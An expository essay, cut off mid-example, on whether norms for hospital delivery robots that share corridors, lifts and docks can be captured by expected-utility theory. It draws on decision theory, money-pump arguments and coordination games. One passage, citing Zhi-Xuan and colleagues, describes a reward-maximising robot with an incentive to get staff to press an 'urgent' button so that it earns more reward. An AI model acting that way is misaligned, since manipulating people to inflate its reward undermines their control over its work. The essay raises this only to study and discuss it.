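# Norms beyond expected-utility maximisation for robots that act together

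## Expected utility, norms and robots that share a space

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent scores each possible outcome of an action, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and takes the action with the highest total. Much of the mathematics engineers use for robot planning and learning is a version of this rule. People also expect robots that work among them to follow norms. A hospital porter knows to keep trolleys clear of fire doors, let others out of the lift before getting in, and stick to the job agreed with colleagues. Staff will want the same from a delivery robot. Philosophers, economists and roboticists disagree about whether such norms fit inside the expected-utility calculation or require something in addition to it. The question gets harder when several robots act together, because what one ought to do depends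 on what the others are doing. Most of the difficulties arise even in a hospital where three delivery robots share one narrow corridor, one lift and two charging docks with staff and patients.

### The expected-utility rule

The theory has three parts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022): a utility function u, which gives every outcome a real number; a probability function, which gives every event a number between 0 and 1; and a rule for combining them. If an option has possible outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

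EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a rational agent prefers one option to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

Suppose one of the hospital robots is low on charge. The near dock is free with probability 0.7. If it is free, the robot is soon back at work, which has utility 10. If another robot is there, the robot has to turn round and cross the building, which has utility 2. The far dock is certainly free but takes longer to reach, so going there has utility 7. Heading for the near dock has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is more than 7, so the robot goes there. It would choose the far dock if the probability of the near one being free were below 0.625, the value at which both options have an expected utility of 7.

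The probabilities in such a sum might come from the robot's logs. The utilities are harder to justify, and the classic justification runs through preferences. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, or axioms, then some utility function exists whose expected value the agent maximises. For any gambles A, B and C:

- Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
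- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same C, in the same proportions, does not change which of A and B ranks higher.

The break-even point at the docks illustrates continuity. A sure trip to the far dock is exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.625 chance of the best outcome and a 0.375 chance of the worst. One could measure the far dock's utility by setting the ends of the scale at 10 and 2 and finding the gamble that the agent considers exactly as good as the sure trip. The ends are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, doesn't change any choice. Leonard Savage proved a companion theorem in 1954 for agents that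 supply their own probabilities.

The axioms don't limit what an outcome may contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary authors let an outcome include any fact about the situation that matters to the agent, so "the robot recharged and left a colleague stranded" can be a different outcome from "the robot recharged". Defenders of the theory rely on this freedom when discussing norms, and much of the dispute over the axioms is about how far it extends.

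### From a single choice to a policy

A delivery round consists of hundreds of small choices, each of which changes what the robot can do next. The usual model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, how much charge it has, what it is carrying, which floor the lift is on), a set of actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number assigned to taking an action in a state. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that picking a policy this way is an instance of maximising expected utility, with the sum of rewards over the whole round as the utility.

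Designers often discount later rewards so that a robot does not waste time. In Murphy's illustration, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17.

If the designers know all the probabilities and there are few enough states, they can compute the best policy directly. Usually they cannot, so the robot learns by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. In one common version, Q-learning, the robot keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate slightly towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. Once the estimates settle, the robot's policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

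With several robots, the model becomes a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. The University of Queensland lecture notes *Multi-agent reinforcement learning* define it as a Markov decision process with one action and one reward for each agent. The next state and each agent's reward depend on the joint action, which is the combination of actions all the agents take at once.

Suppose robots A and B run low on charge at the same moment while both docks are free. A robot alone at the near dock gets 10, and one alone at the far dock gets 7. If both head for the near dock, each has an even chance of arriving first and getting 10 or arriving second and getting 2, so each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. A therefore does better at the far dock if B is heading for the near one, with 7 against 6, and better at the near dock if B is heading for the far one. In game theory, a "best response" is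 the action with the highest expected reward given fixed policies for everyone else. A's best response depends on B's policy and B's on A's, so neither robot can calculate its expected utility without some estimate of what the other will do.

The simplest way round this is for each robot to learn as if it were alone, treating the others as part of its environment. This assumes that the others' behaviour doesn't change, which is false if they are learning too, and Murphy warns that agents learning side by side may never settle into stable behaviour. Another option is to treat the whole fleet as one agent with one reward. This is easy when all the agents have the same goal. When they don't, there may be no single reward that represents all their goals, and a hospital also contains patients and nurses with their own interests.

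### What makes something a norm

A norm is a standard that classifies behaviour as required, permitted or forbidden in a given context, and that an agent is physically able to break. Logicians usually define obligation, permission and prohibition in terms of one another: a prohibition on an action is an obligation not to do it, and an agent has permission to act when it has no obligation to refrain.

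Writers disagree about what makes a standard of behaviour a norm. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count an instruction as a norm when enough members of a community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. The demand distinguishes a norm, such as queuing at a counter, from a widespread habit, such as putting milk in coffee. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tie norms more closely to enforcement in *NormGym*, a test that places an AI agent in a simulated community with a rule it has not been told. They define a norm as a public classification of behaviour backed by visible sanctions, which are other people's responses to norm-breaking, such as reprimands, penalties or exclusion. Malle and colleagues had already argued against including sanctions in the definition, since a community might keep a norm without ever needing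 to punish anyone. That seems right for a hospital, where a rule that every robot has always kept is still a rule. But sanctions may be the best evidence for a newcomer trying to find out what the rule is.

Norms also vary in strength and apply to particular places. English phrases for disapproval range from "it is frowned upon" to "it is forbidden", and in preliminary research Malle and colleagues found high agreement on how such phrases rank. When they asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms mentioned applied to only one scene. If a robot had a single list of rules for a whole building, most of them would be irrelevant in any one place.

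Unlike norms, physical constraints cannot be broken. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives the example of a car, which can run a red light but cannot drive through a concrete barrier. In the test by Li and colleagues, walls block movement, but an agent can still take a step that breaks the community's norm, and it is then marked with a red X. An agent therefore cannot learn the norm just by working out which moves are possible.

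Engineers can sometimes turn a norm into a constraint. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) distinguishes regimentation, which makes a violation impossible by construction, from enforcement, which detects and sanctions violations. A hospital can regiment "no delivery robots in the operating theatre" with a door that will not open for them. Regimentation is limited when the norm concerns a physical state rather than an action, because the system can block only the commands that would lead to that state. For example, software can refuse every command to stop in the corridor, but a robot will still stop there if its battery dies.

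A goal gives the robot something to achieve or maintain, such as delivering a blood sample or keeping its charge above a threshold, while a norm determines which ways of doing so are acceptable. In NormGym, an agent can complete its task while breaking the norm, and Li and colleagues designed the test episodes so that the shortest route always breaks it.

The line between norms and utilities is more contested. Sifakis reserves the term "value system" for whatever assigns utilities to outcomes and lets a robot weigh benefits against drawbacks. After weighing them, a robot may decide to break a norm and risk the sanction, but the action remains prohibited. An expected-utility theorist can answer that the norm still enters the decision as a reduction in utility. NormGym scores its agents this way, subtracting a fixed penalty from the task reward at each step if the agent has drawn a sanction.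 In the earlier example, a penalty of 1 for heading to the near dock lowers that option's expected utility from 7.6 to 6.6, so the robot goes to the far dock. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it only to 7.1, which is still higher than the far dock's expected utility, so the robot breaks the norm.

### What counts as what

"Do not block the corridor" is a regulative norm, one that requires, permits or forbids something. A robot's sensors measure positions and distances, so to follow this norm the robot also needs a constitutive norm that defines blocking. Constitutive norms have the form "A counts as B in context C". A thesis on norm-following agents, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), takes the idea from the philosopher John Searle and illustrates it with shoplifting. Leaving a shop with an unpaid item counts as stealing it, unless the person is the manager. Similarly,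 a hospital might specify that standing still in a corridor for more than ten seconds with less than 1.5 metres of free width counts as blocking it, unless a nurse has told the robot to wait there.

Such rules chain together. In an example from *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a signed contract makes someone an employee, and employees may enter the office. A mistake early in the chain affects the rules that depend on it. If the hospital's definition of blocking leaves out the space in front of the lift doors, a robot can stand there all morning with no violation recorded.

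Some acts also create new norms. *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* (2025) describes eFLINT, a language for writing norms in software, and distinguishes permission from institutional power, the ability to change who owes what. For example, signing a purchase agreement creates an obligation to pay. In the hospital, a nurse who marks a delivery as urgent gives the robot a new duty. Someone may have this power without permission to use it, such as a visitor who can create the duty by pressing the "urgent" button but is not allowed to.

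The Pinocchio thesis also divides norms into legal, social and ethical ones. Legal norms come from legislation and official regulations. A delivery robot would have to obey a rule against parking in front of a fire exit, for example. Social norms come from how people in a place treat one another and are often unwritten. A robot follows one when it lets passengers step out of the lift before it rolls in. Ethical norms concern harm, fairness or what people owe each other. A robot with two deliveries and time for only one would follow an ethical norm by going to the patient who would suffer more from waiting. The same rule can belong to more than one group, since the law on fire exits also protects people from harm.

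### Three robots, a corridor, a lift and two docks

In the hospital example, robot A carries medicines from the pharmacy, robot B takes specimens to the laboratory, and robot C moves linen and meals. The corridor is just wide enough for a bed to pass one robot, but not two robots side by side. The lift holds one bed, or one robot and a few people. The near dock is beside the lift, and the far dock is at the other end of the building.

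Real hospitals have much the same arrangement. In March 2026, two Moscow hospitals began a trial with three delivery robots each. Over three months, the robots made 2,685 deliveries in one hospital and 1,905 in the other, mostly laboratory runs, according to Moskva News Agency's *Ракова сообщила о первых итогах пилота с роботами-доставщиками в больницах Москвы* (2026).

Docks and lifts are scarce enough for the rules about them to matter. In *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots*, Siwek and Świetlicka (2026) simulated a hospital using 33,079 transport requests from the University Medical Center Freiburg. Under their battery and charger assumptions, a robot can spend about two hours on missions before it drops to a quarter of its charge, and then needs roughly an hour and forty minutes at a dock. With three robots and two docks, a robot will sooner or later find both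 docks taken. Lift capacity can matter even more. In one scenario with only human porters, raising the assumed lift capacity from two to four cut late deliveries from 55.11 percent to 3.18 percent. The paper also reproduces a photograph of a sign on the service lifts at Danbury Hospital in Connecticut that reads "Robot Has Priority".

Five norms govern the three robots:

| Norm | Content | Kind |
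|---|---|---|
| Last dock | Do not take the last free dock if you can finish your next delivery without charging. | Prohibition, social |
| Corridor | Do not block the corridor, and clear it at once in an emergency. | Prohibition and obligation, legal |
| Lift | Let people and robots out before you enter, and give way to a patient in a bed. | Obligation, social |
| Shared plan | Keep to your part of the plan, even if a detour would suit your own deliveries better. | Obligation, social |
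| Worst-off first | When deliveries compete, serve first the patient whom a delay would leave worst off. | Obligation, moral |

Some of these have working counterparts in Singapore. Changi General Hospital's *Driving automation in and beyond healthcare* describes a robot there named Temi-Bot, which pauses at the lift lobby so that Missy-Bot, from a different manufacturer, can come out first. The software that links them also covers emergencies such as a fire alarm or a "code blue", the call for a patient whose heart or breathing has stopped. The robots typically respond by finding a nearby parking spot, according to the hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare* (2020).

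The same software comes closer to the expected-utility rule for ordinary traffic. When routes clash, each fleet of robots proposes itineraries, and a third-party judge picks the combination with the lowest penalty. The slides of Changi General Hospital's *Robotics Middleware for Healthcare (RoMi-H)* (2021) suggest measuring the penalty as the sum of all delays, weighted by the importance of each task. Such a sum can favour a plan that makes one delivery wait a long time if the others gain enough. The worst-off norm is meant to prevent this when the long wait falls on the sickest patient.

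Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* starts from a robot that can use either of two chargers and another that can use only one of them. Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating robots from different makers, queues requests for places first come, first served. A robot that finds no free place goes to a waiting point. The order doesn't depend on battery level, so a robot with half its charge left can take the last dock ahead of one that is nearly empty if it requests the dock sooner.

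## What norms ask of a single choice

A robot that maximises expected utility gives each outcome one score and uses that score in every choice. If docking scores higher than waiting, it scores higher whatever other options the robot has. The last-dock norm, by contrast, can permit a robot to take the near dock when a second dock is empty at the far end of the building and forbid it when the second dock is occupied, even if nothing else differs.

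### From the last apple to the last dock

A dinner guest who can take the last apple in a basket or nothing takes nothing, out of good manners. If the basket holds two apples, the same guest takes one. The economist Amartya Sen described this case in 1993, and *External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) takes it as its starting point.

Suppose robot C is at half charge, which is enough for its next delivery, so the last-dock norm applies to it. When another robot is in the far dock, C's menu of options is {wait, near dock}, and C waits. When both docks are free, its menu is {wait, near dock, far dock}, and C takes the near dock.

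These two choices break a consistency requirement that economists call condition α. Under this condition, an agent that chooses an option from a large menu must also choose it from any smaller menu that still contains it.

1. From {wait, near dock, far dock}, C takes the near dock. If C is maximising a fixed utility u, then u(near dock) is at least as high as u(wait).
2. Another robot takes the far dock, and the menu shrinks to {wait, near dock}.
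3. The utilities have not changed, so condition α requires C to take the near dock again.
4. C waits and leaves the near dock alone. It would do this only if u(wait) were higher than u(near dock), which contradicts step 1.

No assignment of numbers to the options fits C's choices, and adding probabilities doesn't help, because each option's result is certain. C's ranking of two options changes with what else is on offer, which is called menu dependence. Its choices also violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard condition for inferring people's preferences from their choices. An engineer who tried to infer C's utility function from its logs would conclude that C was erratic.

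Some menu dependence comes from information rather than norms. In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays at home on hearing that the host is also offering cocaine. The longer menu is evidence about the host. The person's ranking of outcomes can stay the same, with tea in a drug-free house first, staying at home second, and tea in a house where people take cocaine last. Only the probabilities change, and expected-utility theory was built to handle that. C, by contrast, learns nothing new about the near dock when the far one fills up.

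### Choosing the best of what the norm leaves

Bossert and Suzumura represent a norm as a set of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option on that menu. The agent still picks the best option by a ranking that never changes, but only from the options the norm allows on the present menu. For C, the forbidden pairs are ({wait, near dock}, near dock) and ({wait, far dock}, far dock). C ranks the near dock first, the far dock second and waiting last.

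| Free docks | Menu | Forbidden | Remaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near only | wait, near | near | wait | wait |
| Far only | wait, far | far | wait | wait |
| Both | wait, near, far | none | wait, near, far | near |

One ranking now explains all three choices. C's waiting beside the near dock is not evidence that it ranks waiting above using that dock, because the dock was never one of its options.

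Bossert and Suzumura also prove exactly when a norm plus a single complete and transitive ranking can explain an agent's choices. They count an option x as revealed to be at least as good as y only if the agent chose x from some menu on which the norm permitted y. The explanation exists if and only if the agent's choices from each menu include every permitted option that these comparisons place at least as high as all the other permitted options, directly or through a chain. If the norm forbids nothing, their account becomes the classical theory of rational choice.

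The condition still rules out some pairs of choices. Suppose C takes the near dock from the full menu but later, when its charge is too low to wait, takes the far dock from {near dock, far dock}. The norm forbids neither dock on either menu, so no ranking fits both choices and C is inconsistent.

Another proposal shows why it matters that the forbidden pairs don't depend on the agent's own tastes. In 1996, Nick Baigent and Wulf Gaertner formalised a rule of politeness under which an agent never takes the single option it likes best and takes the second best instead. Bossert and Suzumura object that a guest offered one apple and one orange has no duty to take the orange just because they prefer apples, since everyone else at the table may prefer oranges. At the docks, the same rule would send C to the far dock whenever both were free, though nobody asked it to make that sacrifice.

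Their own model assumes that every menu has at least one option the norm permits. Situations where every option breaks some norm need separate treatment.

### Who chooses, and what was promised

A forbidden pair specifies a menu and an option, but some norms also depend on who is choosing. If robot B's battery is nearly empty, B may take the last dock when C may not, even though the dock, the menu and the other robots are the same. Each robot therefore needs its own set of forbidden pairs. It can also matter how a robot came to be somewhere. If a nurse pushes C into the last dock to clear the floor, C hasn't broken the norm that forbade it to go there.

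Norms addressed to particular agents also differ from goals about the total number of violations. Suppose robot A could block the corridor for a minute to prevent B and C from each blocking it for a minute later. A utility function that subtracts the same amount for every blockage favours this, because it results in one blockage instead of two. The corridor norm forbids A to block the corridor, even to prevent other violations.

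Promises make a robot's obligations depend on the past. Suppose C told A this morning that it would leave the near dock free until A came back from the laboratory. By noon, the docks, the charge levels and the deliveries may be just as they would have been without the promise, but C now has an obligation that it would otherwise lack. A utility function over the physical state at noon would then have the same value with or without the promise, so it cannot represent the obligation. Reward signals without memory have the same problem. Promises between robots that are carrying out a plan together raise further questions about what a group can require of its members.

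### Putting the norm into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility have a strong reply to all these cases: the outcomes were described too crudely. In one version of the reply, which doesn't mention norms, C's utility function includes the delay to a robot that arrives after C has taken the last dock. When both docks are free, the risk of such a delay is smaller, so docking is worth more. For most of the day, C therefore behaves as it would under the norm. The results differ on a quiet night when C knows that A and B have enough charge to last until morning. Taking the last dock would then delay nobody, but the norm as written still forbids it.

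The fuller version includes the violation in the outcome. "Taking the near dock while another stays free" might have utility 10, waiting 4, and "taking the last dock" 2. C then waits when only the near dock is free, since 4 is more than 2, and takes it when both are free, since 10 is more than 4. Both choices maximise the same fixed utility function, and the contradiction disappears because taking the near dock in step 1 and taking it in step 4 now count as different outcomes. "Docking after promising not to" and "being pushed into the dock by a nurse" can also have their own utilities. The theory allows this because it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome.

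It can also guide C when C does not know what its menu is, which a set of forbidden pairs cannot do. If C estimates a probability q that the far dock is free, heading for the near one has an expected utility of 10q + 2(1 − q), which is higher than that of waiting whenever q is above 0.25. If the hospital thinks that is too lax, it can lower the utility of taking the last dock to −20, and C will then wait unless q is above 0.8.

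Critics answer that a theory with this much freedom rules out almost no behaviour. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out that many kinds of behaviour can trivially count as maximising utility, including that of an "agent" that does nothing. Even if C took docks at random, one could construct a utility function that scored each choice highest in its exact circumstances. A designer therefore learns nothing about what C will do next from knowing that it maximises some function of this kind.

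The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends expected-utility theory, accepts in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that any sequence of choices would be compatible with the requirements of rationality if there were no limit on how finely one could divide up outcomes. He therefore treats two outcomes as the same if and only if a rational agent is required to be indifferent between them. Suppose someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home when those are the only two options. On Gustafsson's view, this person may reasonably care about being a coward, which is a fact about staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. A difference in the available options is not enough by itself to make two outcomes different.

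With this remedy, C can distinguish taking the last dock from taking one of two if there is something objectionable about taking the last one. But the judgement that taking it is objectionable comes from the norm. An engineer who writes "taking the last dock: 2" into a utility function has already decided that the norm exists, when it applies and how much weight it gets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an agent can use expected-utility theory to work out how to satisfy its preferences, but not which preferences are acceptable.

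The same complaint applies to Bossert and Suzumura, who place almost no restriction on where the forbidden pairs come from. If someone fills the list after seeing the choices, with every option the agent didn't take, the norm leaves only the chosen options on each menu, and any behaviour passes the test. Both approaches can rule out behaviour only if somebody settles the norm before looking at the choices. Once that is done, the redescription reply works mathematically for the dock case, and the open question is which format is easier to write, check and correct.

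### "Never" at one in a million

Redescription works less well for norms that hold whatever the stakes. If a violation has a finite penalty, some benefit is large enough to outweigh it. But a hospital that says "never block the corridor during an emergency" may mean that no number of punctual deliveries could justify blocking it. Most such prohibitions are also unclear about actions that only risk a violation.

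A finite penalty for blocking a resuscitation team turns a rule never to block the team into a trade-off against the value of a delivery. Suppose every trip along the corridor carries a one-in-a-million chance that the robot will break down in front of the team. A delivery is worth 10, and staying in the dock is worth 0 and carries no risk. If the penalty for a blockage is K, each trip has an expected penalty of K divided by a million, so the robot sets off as long as K is below ten million.

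If the penalty is infinite, every trip has an expected utility of minus infinity, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite loss is an infinite expected loss. Parking across the corridor on purpose has the same expected utility, so the robot can no longer distinguish a tiny risk from a certainty. Lexicographic priority, in which a lower concern counts only where the higher ones are tied, avoids this. The robot first minimises the probability of a blockage and considers deliveries only to break ties. It then prefers a one-in-a-million risk to a one-in-two risk, but it never leaves the dock, because staying there carries no risk of a blockage.

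An absolute prohibition on blockages breaks the continuity axiom, whether it is expressed as infinite disvalue or as lexicographic utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about both in general. Continuity requires some gamble between a successful delivery and a blockage to be exactly as good as staying put. Under an absolute prohibition, a gamble with any chance of a blockage, however small, is worse than staying put, and a certain delivery is better, so no gamble is equally good.

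Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. The idea goes back to Nicolaus Bernoulli in the eighteenth century, and a few contemporary philosophers defend it. If the hospital treats anything below one in 100,000 as zero, its robots can work. But the result then depends on how one divides the activity. A hundred hospitals working at the pace of the busier hospital in the Moscow trial would make about 10.7 million robot deliveries in ten years, and an event with a one-in-a-million chance per delivery would happen about eleven times. The programme as a whole would almost certainly lead to what the norm forbids, even though the risk of each delivery is small enough to ignore.

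A limit on total risk addresses the way risks add up over many trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention this kind of model, constrained maximisation, in which an agent maximises some values while keeping others within a range. If the hospital caps the yearly probability of an emergency blockage at one in a thousand, its robots can make roughly a thousand such trips a year, and someone has to decide which deliveries justify them. This is a workable engineering rule, but it permits some risk of violations, and a person who said "never" might not recognise it as what they meant.

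The prohibition can also apply to what the robot does rather than to what happens. Scheutz and Arnold (2016), in *Feats without Heroes*, distinguish norms about actions from norms about states. A robot can comply with "never choose to stop in the corridor during an emergency" with certainty, because stopping due to a motor failure is not a choice. The hospital would then need a separate standard of care for breakdowns, such as a maintenance schedule. A milder uncertainty remains when the robot cannot tell whether there is an emergency. If it hears running feet behind it, it has to act on some probability that a resuscitation team is coming, and the norm doesn't specify how high that probability must be before the robot has to keep moving.

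### Can anyone exploit a robot that breaks the axioms?

If some norms conflict with the axioms, it matters what an agent loses by breaking the axioms. The best-known answer is the money pump. Gustafsson describes an academic in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The academic prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to this offer, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, and the full professorship to the associate professorship. A dean who knows this charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the process.

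An agent that can look ahead escapes this version by stopping after the first swap. Gustafsson therefore reverses the order. The dean first asks for a small payment to go away. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer the associate professorship in exchange for the full one, and if the academic refuses that too, the assistant professorship. Reasoning backwards, the academic would accept the last offer, and so would accept the associate post before it to avoid ending up as an assistant. Refusing to pay therefore means becoming an associate professor, which the academic likes less than being a full professor minus a small sum. So the academic pays at once to keep a post they could have kept for free. Gustafsson thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone is likely to meet such a dean, because the argument is about the structure of the preferences.

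C's behaviour at the docks does not have this structure. When it has only two options, it chooses waiting over either dock and the near dock over the far one, so there is no cycle. C might pay to have the far dock opened and then not use it. This looks odd, but the payment gets C a charge that the norm would otherwise have ruled out. Absolute prohibitions conflict with continuity, the axiom with the weakest support. Gustafsson offers compelling money pumps for the other three axioms, but the argument for continuity is only "almost" one.

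Most of the dispute is about completeness. A hospital's norms may not rank every pair of options. Suppose they do not settle whether a robot should serve ward 3 first (X) or ward 5 first (Y). The robot might be indifferent, in which case saving a minute on X would make it prefer X. Or it might have what philosophers call a preferential gap, in which case it would still not prefer X after the minute was saved. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, illustrates such a gap with a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who cannot rank the two may still be unable to when offered the egg plus a dollar.

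Gaps in a robot's preferences seem to leave it open to exploitation. Let X− be X with a pointless two-minute delay. The robot can have X now, or move on to a choice between X− and Y. It may move on, since Y is no worse than X, and then pick X−, since X− is no worse than Y. It ends up with X− when it could have had X. Gustafsson acknowledges that nothing forces the robot to do this, and so builds a longer sequence for a cautious agent, which avoids any step that might turn out worse and cannot turn out better. The robot starts with X and receives four offers in turn: X−, then a still worse X−−, then Y, then a slightly worse Y−. If it refuses them all, it keeps X.

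- At the last offer it might pick either Y− or X.
- At the third, refusing Y therefore risks Y− and can lead to nothing it prefers to Y, so it would accept Y.
- At the second, it might pick either X−− or Y.
- At the first, refusing X− therefore risks X−− and can lead to nothing it prefers to X−, so it accepts X− and pays for what it already had.

Thornley replies that such an agent needs only one further policy, which is never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. A robot with this policy will not take X−− after refusing X−, or Y− after refusing Y, so refusing no longer carries the risk that motivated each step. Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023)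 formally states a choice rule of this kind and proves that agents who follow it are immune to every money pump in which their own preferences would compel them to lose.

The two sides disagree over what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it passed up earlier. Gustafsson treats a refused offer as irrelevant to later choices, while Thornley's policy requires the agent to take it into account. Norms about promises give some independent support to Thornley's side, since they also make what an agent should do now depend on the past. Gustafsson could answer that a broken promise belongs in the description of the outcome, but that would bring back the argument about redescription.

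Another objection is that the gaps in an agent's preferences will not last. *Why not subagents* argues that systems with incomplete preferences tend to commit themselves in advance in ways that complete those preferences. Thornley replies that this assumes a particular decision rule, under which the agent refuses any trade that looks worse by even one of its several standards. A commenter on Petersen's post similarly argues that once an agent has settled on a plan, it acts as though its preferences were complete. Petersen replies that an agent that picks Y over an improved X today may pick the improved X tomorrow, so nobody can infer a stable preference from its behaviour. The commenter's worry still matters in a hospital, because staff see only the plan the robot carries out, not the others it would have been willing to follow.

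Thornley also points out that "coherence theorems" do not show, as people who work on AI safety often claim, that any agent will either maximise expected utility or follow a strategy that is worse than another it could have followed. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not refer to such strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they depend on assumptions that one can reject, such as separability. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so rejecting completeness weakens those arguments too.

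Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley and Petersen to argue that rational agents need not be expected-utility maximisers, and that designers may have reasons to build something else. One reason is that a maximiser can have an incentive to influence the context it works in. Suppose a delivery robot earns higher rewards in "urgent" mode and maximises its total reward over the day. It then has an incentive to get people to press the urgent button. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving such a system complete preferences within each schedule of contexts and preference gaps between schedules, so that it works hard in any mode but has no reason to steer people towards a particular one. They admit that it is unclear how to build this at scale. Much of a delivery robot's day consists of narrow tasks without sharp moral dilemmas, where people are willing to trade one value off against another,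 and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can be adequate for such tasks.

### Norms for a robot that is short of time

Scheutz and Arnold give a separate reason for building norms into robots, which is that a robot may have to act before it can find out an action's chances of success, costs and benefits. They grant that a robot with perfect information could calculate the best action from these, so their reason doesn't depend on any flaw in expected utility as an ideal.

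In Scheutz and Arnold's main example, a robot is repairing a road with a jackhammer when a child runs after a ball into the path of a car that cannot stop in time. If the robot steps in, it may be destroyed, and it cannot reliably predict the results of its possible actions. Better sensors would help it measure the car's speed and the child's position, but Scheutz and Arnold expect such situations to remain too complex for anything except a rough-and-ready method. A norm gives the robot something to act on at once. They write a norm as a context that implies that an action or a state is, or is not, obligatory or permitted. Here the context is a child in the path of a car, and the obligatory state is that the child is safe. The robot may reach that state by means no human repair worker would consider, such as detaching one of its own limbs and using it as a tool.

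Norms can also help when a robot has time to decide but cannot predict the outcome. In another of their cases, a domestic robot has to recharge overnight, but its owner, who is severely depressed, asks it to stay by the bed. The robot cannot predict what the owner will do if left alone, but it can follow a norm that puts helping a person in crisis ahead of avoiding damage to its battery.

Scheutz and Arnold allow that one might rank such norms by their consequences. On this rule-utilitarian reading, people work out in advance which rules lead to the best results overall, and the robot follows them without repeating the calculation. Suppose that when a "code blue" sounds, a robot needs five seconds to work out the best place to pull in, and that place is three seconds closer than the nearest marked bay. A fixed rule of heading for the nearest bay then clears the corridor two seconds sooner,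 so an expected-utility maximiser choosing a rule for the robot would choose this one. More generally, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Modibo Camara showing that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so real agents have to approximate.

Scheutz and Arnold do not commit to this reading. The order of priority could also rest on duties, and they describe their approach as neither simply duty-based nor consequentialist. They leave it to designers and public debate to decide which norms a robot should have and which come first.

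Which of these readings is right affects what C should do on the quiet night when only one dock is free and the other robots have all the charge they need. If the last-dock norm is a substitute for a calculation that C usually cannot make, it does not bind C when C can make the calculation and sees that nobody will be delayed. A rule-utilitarian would ask whether robots that make such exceptions judge them correctly often enough to do better than robots that never make any. If the norm is a demand that the hospital's staff make of every robot, C should follow it until they change it.

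## What norms ask of agents acting together

A robot can follow the last-dock norm by itself. Other norms, such as keeping to a shared plan and serving the worst-off patient first, apply to it as a member of a group. They require it to consider everyone's actions together, what it owes its partners, and how the benefits of its work are distributed among people.

### Two robots meet in the corridor

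Robots A and B are approaching each other in the corridor, and each has to choose a side before it knows what the other will do. If both keep to their own left, they pass and each gets 2. If both keep right, they also pass, but each ends up on the wrong side for its next door and gets 1. If one keeps left and the other keeps right, they head for the same wall, both have to stop, and each gets 0.

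| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call this a Hi-Lo game. The players' interests don't conflict, and people almost always coordinate on the better outcome, as Hakli (2016) notes in *Team Reasoning and Group Agency*. Standard game theory cannot explain why. If A thinks that B will keep left with probability p, keeping left is worth 2p to A and keeping right is worth 1 − p, so A should keep left only if p is above one third. As at the docks, each robot's best response depends on what the other will do. Both keeping left and both keeping right are Nash equilibria, combinations in which no player gains by changing only their own action.

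An engineer might program each robot to assume the other is equally likely to keep left or right. Keeping left is then worth 1 and keeping right 0.5, so both keep left. But this shortcut can fail even when both robots aim only to maximise the fleet's score. Suppose the lift doors are on A's left. A standoff against that wall blocks the lift and scores −3 for the fleet. The other scores are the same as before: 0 for a standoff against the other wall, 2 for passing on the left and 1 for passing on the right.

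- A expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−3) = −0.5 from keeping left and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from keeping right, so it keeps right.
- B expects 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1 from keeping left and 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × 1 = −1 from keeping right, so it keeps left.

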